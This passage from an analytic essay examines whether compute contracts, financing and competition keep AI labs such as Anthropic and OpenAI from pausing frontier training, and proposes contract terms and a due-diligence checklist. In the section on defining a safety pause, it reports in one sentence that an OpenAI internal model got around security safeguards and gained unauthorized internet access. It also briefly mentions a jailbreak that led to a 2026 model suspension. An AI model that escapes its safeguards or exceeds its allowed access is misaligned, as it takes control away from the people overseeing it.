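The table fits the financing account from September 2023 to February 2026, since the promise shrank as the money grew. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points to the same pattern by setting the 2023 promise beside the $4 billion valuation.

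But almost everything in AI was growing over those years. Better models brought in more revenue and investment, and they gave Anthropic stronger rivals and more to lose by falling behind. Any of these could have weakened the promise, and the revisions would have come at the same times. Because there were only two major revisions, nearly any number that rose over the period would seem to explain them.

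The order of events also weakens the financing account somewhat. Anthropic dropped the promise in February and signed its largest known cloud commitments in April. Its executives may well have expected those deals in February, and the company had already committed $30 billion to Microsoft and announced a $50 billion data center plan with Fluidstack. But the company had been discussing the change internally for about a year, since before the Microsoft and Fluidstack deals. Dropping the promise could even have helped bring about the April deals by making suppliers more willing to sign.

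The clause about other developers is better evidence than the dates. Anthropic wrote it in 2023, when it had few commitments to anyone, so the company was concerned about rivals from the beginning.

Other labs provide a comparison. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to say that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Google pays for its AI research mostly out of its own profits and doesn't need investment from a chipmaker or cloud provider. Two months later, OpenAI, which depended on outside money, reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both labs made their promises conditional on what rivals did despite very different funding, as the competition account predicts. The comparison is imperfect because Google also sells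 computing to other labs and neither company had originally promised as much as Anthropic.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's other top model. The government acted after companies reported a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours.

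The order had no end date. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, written later that month, describes the models as still unavailable. They were probably back before October, since Mowshowitz lists complaints about Fable's handling of customer data among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. The suspension therefore lasted between several days and about three and a half months, too wide a range to estimate its cost per day.

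Second-quarter revenue gives a better idea of the early damage. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that before the order, the company had told investors to expect $10.9 billion for the quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the first. Kahn puts its actual first-half revenue at $16.28 billion, which leaves about $11.5 billion for the second quarter. Anthropic therefore beat its forecast by roughly $0.6 billion, even though its best models were off the market from June 12.

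But Anthropic might have beaten the forecast by more without the suspension. In late May its revenue was running at about $47 billion a year, which would be $2.4 billion over the last 19 days of June. If Fable would have raised sales by a fifth right away, the suspension cost about $0.5 billion that month. The loss was small mainly because Fable had been on sale for only three days, Mythos was available only to about 200 vetted organizations, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Financially, the suspension was much closer to withholding a new model than to the complete withdrawal whose cost was estimated earlier.

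*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* discusses Anthropic's suppliers at length but reports none that invoked a contract term over the suspension. Anthropic kept selling its older models, and the cloud contracts described earlier require payment rather than the release of any particular model. Suppliers had little to enforce as long as Anthropic paid its bills, so the lack of reported enforcement is consistent with both accounts.

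Amazon's part is more surprising because it was Anthropic's largest investor and one of its main suppliers. According to the essay, Amazon's chief executive took the jailbreak report to the White House, and at least five other companies also went to senior officials. Amazon thus helped set off an order that took Anthropic's best models off the market. It may have wanted only to get the jailbreak fixed, and it also owned part of OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models. Still, a supplier that cared only about Anthropic's growth would have had good reason to share the report only with Anthropic.

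The suspension is limited evidence about a voluntary training pause because Anthropic did not choose it, and financing ties would work mainly by influencing the decision to pause. A board that pauses voluntarily has to answer to investors for lost sales and to suppliers for delayed orders, and it can't blame a government order. The order also left Anthropic free to train its next model. The episode does show that the company could lose its newest products for at least a short time and still pay its bills, which agrees with the estimates in the worked calculation.

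### What labs have said about slowing down

On June 4, three days after submitting its draft registration statement, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The company wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Gizmodo quotes Anthropic as saying that it would pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab alone would achieve much less, according to a summary by Fudan University.

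The condition matters because Anthropic owes rent whether or not rivals stop. If contracts were the main obstacle, a joint pause would be little easier for Anthropic than pausing alone. It would be harder in some ways, because with rivals paused too, nobody would want its spare chips. Anthropic's offer suggests that it worries more about rivals than about its contracts. However, Anthropic could make the offer without having to pause, because there was no way to verify a joint pause.

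In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Kaplan, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* names one obstacle to slowing down alone, "intense competitive pressure" on companies and countries, and doesn't mention computing contracts.

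In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like employees have, whatever other labs did. The other two steps he proposed, limits on the rate of progress and an agreement with authoritarian governments, depend on coordination. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work without making them give up commercial advantage.

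Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that he thinks it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Both essays open their case with commercial rivalry and geopolitics, not computing contracts.

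Anthropic's registration statement comes closer to naming contracts as an obstacle, because it warns that revenue must grow rapidly to cover them. Kahn notes that Anthropic also expects its growth to slow. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't pace the frontier alone beyond accepting the evaluators. In his reading, the company also expects to lose to rivals unless it automates AI research. So the filing gives contracts as a reason to grow and rivals as a reason not to slow down alone, but both would be obstacles to a long pause.

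As Anthropic told investors, its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its legal form therefore doesn't require it to put growth first, and its directors could probably defend a pause that cost shareholders money. But the company would still be bound by its contracts.

Amodei backed up the November essay with two actions. The first was to postpone pretraining, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The second is a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, as Häggström (2026) describes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

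Häggström considers two weeks wholly inadequate. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If they are right about the danger, we can't learn much from steps this small about whether Anthropic would accept an expensive one. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes but not always does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term.

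Slowing down may also suit the labs commercially. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but argues that labs could use the time to reduce overhangs, a term that usually means AI abilities that people haven't yet put to use. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A leading lab loses less from a slowdown that applies to every lab. A delay that helps a lab's business can happen despite strong financing ties, so it is poor evidence that the ties are weak.

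### When OpenAI cut its computing plans

Labs also slow down for purely commercial reasons, and OpenAI did so several times in early 2026. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030.

The cut was probably smaller than those two totals suggest, because they cover different periods. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years comes to $175 billion a year, or $875 billion for the five years from 2026 to 2030. $600 billion is about 31% less than that. If OpenAI had planned to spend most of the money after 2030, it may not have cut its planned spending through 2030 at all.

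Nvidia and Amazon, two of OpenAI's suppliers, still invested in its $110 billion funding round, which OpenAI announced a week after the CNBC report. They had presumably negotiated most of the deal before the new target became public, but they went ahead knowing about it.

In March, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a plan to expand their data center campus in Abilene, Texas, after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI said it had decided to put the capacity elsewhere. According to Bloomberg, Nvidia paid the site's developer a $150 million deposit and helped it try to attract Meta as a tenant, partly to keep AMD's chips out. Nvidia therefore seems to have looked for another customer rather than pressing OpenAI to stay, which is what one would expect it to do when capacity is scarce.

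In April, OpenAI put its Stargate UK data center project on hold, blaming energy costs and regulation. It had planned the project with Nvidia and the AI cloud provider Nscale. By August it had agreed to lease the much larger campus in Ohio with Nvidia's guarantee, so the hold in Britain evidently hadn't ended Nvidia's support.

All three changes mostly affected plans, which are much easier to drop than signed take-or-pay contracts. OpenAI still owed Microsoft the $250 billion of cloud spending. It also kept training new models, and investors could take the lower spending target as a sign of financial discipline. A safety halt might worry them more, especially if OpenAI couldn't say when it would end. But the cuts are evidence against the idea that suppliers punish any cutback. They also show that intense competition doesn't stop a lab from cutting its plans when it doubts they will make money.

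### Weighing "The Trillion-Dollar Pause"

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes the fullest case that Anthropic's finances stand in the way of a pause. It examines whether Anthropic's own policy, its customers, its computing partners, the investing public or the trust that elects most of its board has both the power and the will to stop the next training run. It argues that the computing partners make a pause harder, because pausing could become a contract problem with companies that are also among Anthropic's largest investors. It put Anthropic's computing commitments at more than $380 billion in June and described a balance sheet "with no slack".

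The essay's description doesn't fit a short training pause, because Anthropic's later filings show that its cash could easily cover one. The description is more plausible for a pause that lasts for years.

Much of the essay's evidence concerns Anthropic's valuation, which puts a different kind of pressure on the company than its contracts do. Using PitchBook's arithmetic, the essay says the $965 billion valuation makes sense only if Anthropic's revenue reaches $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To pay its contracts and other costs without using its cash, Anthropic would need growth of about 30% a year, which would bring revenue to roughly $194 billion by the end of 2030. Shareholders were therefore counting on about twice the revenue Anthropic needs to cover those costs. Investors with no chips or cloud services to sell would have the same hopes, so circular financing can't fully explain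 them. Disappointing shareholders lowers the share price, while failing to pay suppliers can bankrupt the company.

The essay also discusses Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, which lost the company a $200 million contract. Anthropic told a court that the government's response put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. Over the next three months, Anthropic's valuation more than doubled. The essay concludes that investors reward visible refusals but can't reward restraint in training, because they don't see it. The November postponement is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic's shares rose that day, though perhaps for other reasons.

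To its credit, the essay names three findings that would prove it wrong:

- a public charter that keeps the trust's board majority and explicitly reserves the power to halt development
- a new scaling policy with defined tripwires that outsiders can check
- a material delay that Anthropic discloses and explains to shareholders after its stock exists

The charter partly meets the first test. The trust can still choose most of the directors, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not meet the second test, because it applies to every new frontier model whether or not there is evidence of danger.

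The postponement on November 30 seems to meet the third. It came 11 days after the listing, and Amodei tied any further delay to progress on safety and security. The essay set no minimum length for a delay, although a skeptic could argue that six weeks, at an estimated cost of less than $2 billion, isn't material. The essay was wrong to suggest that nobody at Anthropic could delay the next training run.

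The evidence favors competition as the main reason labs weakened their promises. Anthropic made its promise conditional on rivals before it owed much to suppliers, Google DeepMind made a similar reservation though it didn't need suppliers' money, and labs keep offering to slow down if others do. Financing ties instead explain how long a lab could stay paused. No lab has yet paused long enough to need relief from its suppliers, so that part of the argument rests on contracts and arithmetic. A verified joint pause would best separate the two causes. If rivals had stopped and a lab still refused because of the rent it owed cloud providers, competition could no longer be the reason.

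## How to write contracts and rules that leave room for a pause

A lab can more easily negotiate terms that would make a pause cheaper before it signs a contract, when the supplier still wants the order, than after it stops work. Some of the public contracts already contain such terms, though the companies mostly wrote them for other reasons.

### Defining a safety pause

Any such term must define a safety pause, or a lab could use it to escape a deal it regrets. Two recent delays show how much the wording matters. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. No incident preceded Anthropic's postponement in November. A clause that required an incident would have covered only OpenAI's delay,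 and would have given labs a reason to wait until something went wrong. Both delays would have qualified if the chief executive could declare a pause at will, but a lab that had too few customers could also have used that clause.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests a middle course by contrasting a governed pause with the government's order of June 2026. In a governed pause, the lab follows a rule it accepted in advance and holds back its next model before release. A contract could set such a rule by naming the test results or security failings that start a pause. An outside evaluator could confirm that training had stopped. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, might be able to do this at Anthropic, which agreed in October to let it assess the company's models and safety practices (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The contract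 should also limit the total length of pauses, perhaps to six months in any three years, because a supplier can price a limited risk much more easily than an open-ended one.

### What each term would cost

The simplest change is to extend milestone deadlines by the length of any declared pause. Under the equal tranches assumed earlier, a six-month halt could cost OpenAI the last tranche of its AMD warrant, worth $16 billion at $600 a share. If the October 2030 deadline were extended by six months, OpenAI would lose nothing. AMD would have to issue stock it could otherwise have kept, but it would also sell another gigawatt of chips for an estimated profit of $12.5 billion to $15 billion, leaving a net loss of $1 billion to $3.5 billion. If the chance of such a halt is one in ten, the clause has an expected cost to AMD of $100 million to $350 million at signing. AMD could recover that by offering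 about half a million fewer shares out of 160 million.

OpenAI could abuse the clause by declaring a pause and buying Nvidia's chips during it. To prevent that, the contract could make the deadlines start running again whenever OpenAI adds capacity from another supplier.

A supplier can also let the lab pay later. Broadcom's notes already allow this for Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest, or 13% during a breach. Suppose Google, Amazon and Microsoft accepted similar notes for 90 days of Anthropic's minimum payments, about $8.4 billion, and Anthropic repaid them after two years. It would owe about $10.0 billion at 9% and $10.8 billion at 13%. The lab pays interest for the delay, while the suppliers wait for their money and risk the lab failing first. Google can carry that risk. An AI cloud with its own loans to repay probably can't, unless its lenders agree to wait too.

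A lab close to insolvency might call its troubles a pause so that it could borrow at 9% when no bank would lend to it at that rate. The supplier could require a lab to hold six months of cash before it defers any payments. That would stop most of the abuse but would also exclude some labs that have a real safety reason to pause but little cash.

A right to resell capacity lets a lab recover part of the rent on idle chips. The earlier estimate was that a 90-day training pause would leave Anthropic paying $7.0 billion for idle chips. If Anthropic resold half of that capacity for 70% of what it pays, it would recover about $2.5 billion. The supplier loses business if the new users would otherwise have rented from it directly, so it would probably ask to approve each user and to collect anything they pay above the lab's own rent. Without that second condition, a lab could reserve chips cheaply,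 wait for prices to rise, and resell the capacity at a profit while claiming to pause.

Resale also creates a safety problem. The most likely customer for a large block of training chips is another frontier lab, and a pause achieves little if a rival trains its next model on the idle chips. A lab that is serious about pausing could resell the capacity only for running finished models, and accept a lower price.

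The last change is to the definition of default. Loan agreements often let a lender demand early repayment if the borrower's revenue falls below a set level or the borrower stops carrying on its business, and a lab that withdrew all its models might meet both conditions. A pause clause can suspend those tests for a limited time. It shouldn't excuse unpaid bills, or any lab with a failing product could use it to delay paying its creditors. Because the lender would lose an early warning of financial trouble, it would probably want a higher interest rate or more collateral. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee doesn't need this change, because it depends on insolvency or missed payments.

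### The 90-day exit from SpaceX

Anthropic already has one short notice period, in its agreements with SpaceX, which "may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice", according to SpaceX's May 2026 stock market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that under the original terms either side could first have given notice in about August 2026. Now they have to wait until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest end dates are early April and the end of May. Anthropic therefore couldn't yet give notice in early December 2026. If it gives notice as soon as it can, it will pay SpaceX at most $18.6 billion from December to May, or six months at $3.1 billion each. The full contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion. Deciding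 to stop would not reduce Anthropic's $276.2 billion of take-or-pay minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

SpaceX granted the exit for its own benefit, not to make pausing easier. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the short term was "our request, not theirs", because SpaceX might need the computing back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Google, which rents capacity from SpaceX for $920 million a month, can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026) in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*.

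Few AI clouds could copy these terms. Musk said that lenders had almost stopped financing companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers, according to 杨 in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3*. SpaceX has revenue from rockets and its Starlink satellite service, but an AI cloud has to show lenders long contracts. Even SpaceX is taking a considerable risk, since Anthropic supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*).

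A lab usually pays more for a contract it can leave on short notice. Suppose the same chips cost $1 billion a year under a five-year take-or-pay contract and $1.5 billion a year under a flexible contract with a 90-day exit. Over five years, a lab that never pauses pays $5 billion under the fixed contract and $7.5 billion under the flexible one. If it pauses for one year and gives notice on the first day, it still pays about $6.4 billion under the flexible contract, which is cheaper only if the pause lasts more than about 23 months. At that premium, it makes sense to rent a small part of the capacity on short notice and look for cheaper protection for the rest.

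SpaceX can use the exit too. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors points out that the SpaceX contracts could end before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. A lab that wanted protection only for a pause would ask for an exit that the supplier can't use, and would have to pay extra for it.

### When the law requires the pause

US contract law sometimes excuses a party when a government order makes its promise impracticable to carry out. This rule appears in section 264 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law that many courts follow. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives sellers of goods a similar excuse, even if the order later turns out to be invalid. Neither rule covers a lab that stops by its own choice.

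A regulator's order blocking a training run may not excuse a lab from paying under a take-or-pay contract, because the lab can still pay for its chips even if it can't use them as planned. Courts have dealt with this problem in natural gas contracts. In *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987), a federal appeals court made a pipeline company pay for gas it hadn't taken, although demand had fallen, because the clause was meant to divide that kind of risk. In *International Minerals v. Llano* (1985), another appeals court excused a potash producer that needed less gas after it changed its process to meet a state air pollution rule. That contract lowered the minimum if the buyer was unable to take gas for reasons beyond its control.

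Companies usually deal with events beyond their control in a force majeure clause, which excuses a party from performing, but many of these clauses don't excuse payments. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court said such clauses generally cover only the events they specifically include. A change-in-law clause settles who pays when a new law makes the contract more expensive to perform, and it may protect the supplier instead of the lab. A lab that wants relief should name the event in the contract, such as an order restricting the training, internal use or release of a frontier model, and state whether its payments stop, shrink or are only postponed.

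Some pauses fall between a free choice and a legal order. During the Vietnam War, officials informally pressed McDonnell Douglas to put military orders first, and it delivered airliners late. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an appeals court held that the contract could excuse delays caused by informal requests as well as formal orders. In the June 2026 suspension, the government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the two models from everyone. A supplier could argue that Anthropic chose to cut off its American customers, and Anthropic could answer that it had no other practical way to obey.

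Labs that sign contracts now will also find it hard to argue later that nobody foresaw a limit on training, because the head of Anthropic has publicly asked for one.

### Amodei's waiting period

In his November essay, Dario Amodei proposed that a lab that trains a significantly more capable frontier model should have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. He suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He also wants the government to have the power to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety and security work.

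The parts of this plan would affect a lab's contracts very differently.

| Measure | What the lab has to stop | Contract terms under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Using the new model for capability research | Probably none, since it can still train with older models, sell the new one and buy chips |
| Block on a training run | That run, and perhaps later orders for chips | Take-or-pay rent on idle chips; capacity milestones if it cuts its orders |
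| Block on a release | Selling the new model | Revenue targets, and any loan terms based on revenue |

The Straits Times attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone to investor pressure. Supplier pressure is an unlikely explanation, because a longer wait would barely change the rent and orders suppliers receive. Fear of rivals is a better explanation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called even a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

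Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates rely on modeling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation.

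Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects a 14-day wait to gain two to four weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. If he is right, the wait gains more time than the postponement without leaving expensive chips idle. A regulator that wanted to slow progress without straining the labs' finances would therefore start with the wait.

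Critics on the safety side want much more. Häggström supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add only 12 weeks. Lifland would rather cap the computing that labs use for AI research, which would put more strain on contracts. If a law limited research to half of a lab's computing, Anthropic, which recently used about 80% for research, would need another use for 30% of its capacity. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion a year for computing, and that 30% would account for about $21 billion of it.

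### The objection of regulatory capture

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's support for AI regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a related argument in October. He criticized a draft bill, which he said Anthropic wrote, that treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. Sacks argues that the lower cutoff could burden small developers and give rich labs an edge (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

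David Sacks has also argued that labs don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*), and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The complaint about the cutoff is fair, but Congress could fix it by raising the number. Parekh reports that Amodei's five rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would answer Sacks's objection if the final law kept that limit. On liability, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting regulation "in addition to" existing rules, with no protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A lab that wanted a law for its own benefit would more likely have asked for that protection. Liability works only if the lab can pay for the harm it causes, and a lab that owes its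 suppliers $900.9 billion over time might have little left to compensate victims of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's postponement shows that Sacks is right about permission, at least for a short delay. But a lab that stops alone still pays its suppliers in full and risks losing customers to its rivals. A rule for every frontier lab removes much of the risk of losing customers. Lifland expects bitter disputes over which models to block, but he still prefers the government to decide rather than letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

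The labs' contracts make the accusation of regulatory capture somewhat more plausible. If a legal order to stop training excuses payments that a voluntary pause doesn't, a lab that has reserved too much capacity could profit at its suppliers' expense by lobbying for limits on its own training. Congress could remove that incentive by specifying that such an order lets a lab delay payments but never cancels them.

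### What filings reveal and what they leave out

Stock market filings show a lab's total commitments, its main rights to end contracts and the risks it considers important to investors. They show much less about the conditions that determine what a pause would cost. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity units under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the US rule on confidential and immaterial terms. Companies can use the rule without prior approval, though staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask for the full text. A delayed installment may well matter little to investors in a company with so much cash, but a regulator deciding whether to block a release would want to know about it.

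According to Rijo, the exhibits Anthropic filed in October include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google and a chip lease, but no cloud services contract. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a government order would reduce Anthropic's payments to its three main cloud providers, or whether Anthropic may resell the capacity it buys from them.

SpaceX left its Anthropic agreements out of its filing and defended the omission to SEC staff by citing the 90-day exit. Four months later, Anthropic described longer terms, which is a reason to read both parties' filings.

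Even the reported totals can mislead. Anthropic's November 2 filing put payments for the year to September 2027 at $69.8 billion. Cape Fear Advisors counted about $45.8 billion of firm long-term payments in that year, and another $4.3 billion that was conditional or terminable. The remaining $19.7 billion or so is close to the rent Anthropic could owe SpaceX by the earliest exit dates. If that rent explains the gap, the total leaves out what Anthropic will owe if it stays past those dates, and giving notice wouldn't reduce the total.

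A lab's board can see every contract, so before it approves a new one, it should ask for cash forecasts for a 90-day pause and a one-year pause. Investors could ask how far revenue is above the hidden targets, even as a rough range, and how much of next year's rent the lab could defer. A regulator should ask to see the unredacted contracts in confidence. It also needs to know which suppliers and guarantors must approve a change. Nvidia, for example, has to consent before OpenAI can amend its Ohio leases.

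### A checklist for a new deal

1. What has the lab signed, and how much does it owe if it uses nothing?
2. Which funding does it lose or wait for if it stops training, releasing models or adding capacity?
3. Do deadlines stop during a declared pause, and for how long?
4. Can the lab pay later, at what interest rate and up to what limit?
5. Can it resell capacity, and could the buyer use it to train a frontier model?
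6. Who can end the contract early, and how much notice must they give?
7. Could lower revenue, a withdrawn product or a breach of another contract count as a default?
8. Does the contract mention government orders to stop training or withhold a model, and do they affect payments?
9. Who decides whether a pause is genuine?
10. Which of these answers are blacked out, and who has seen the full text?
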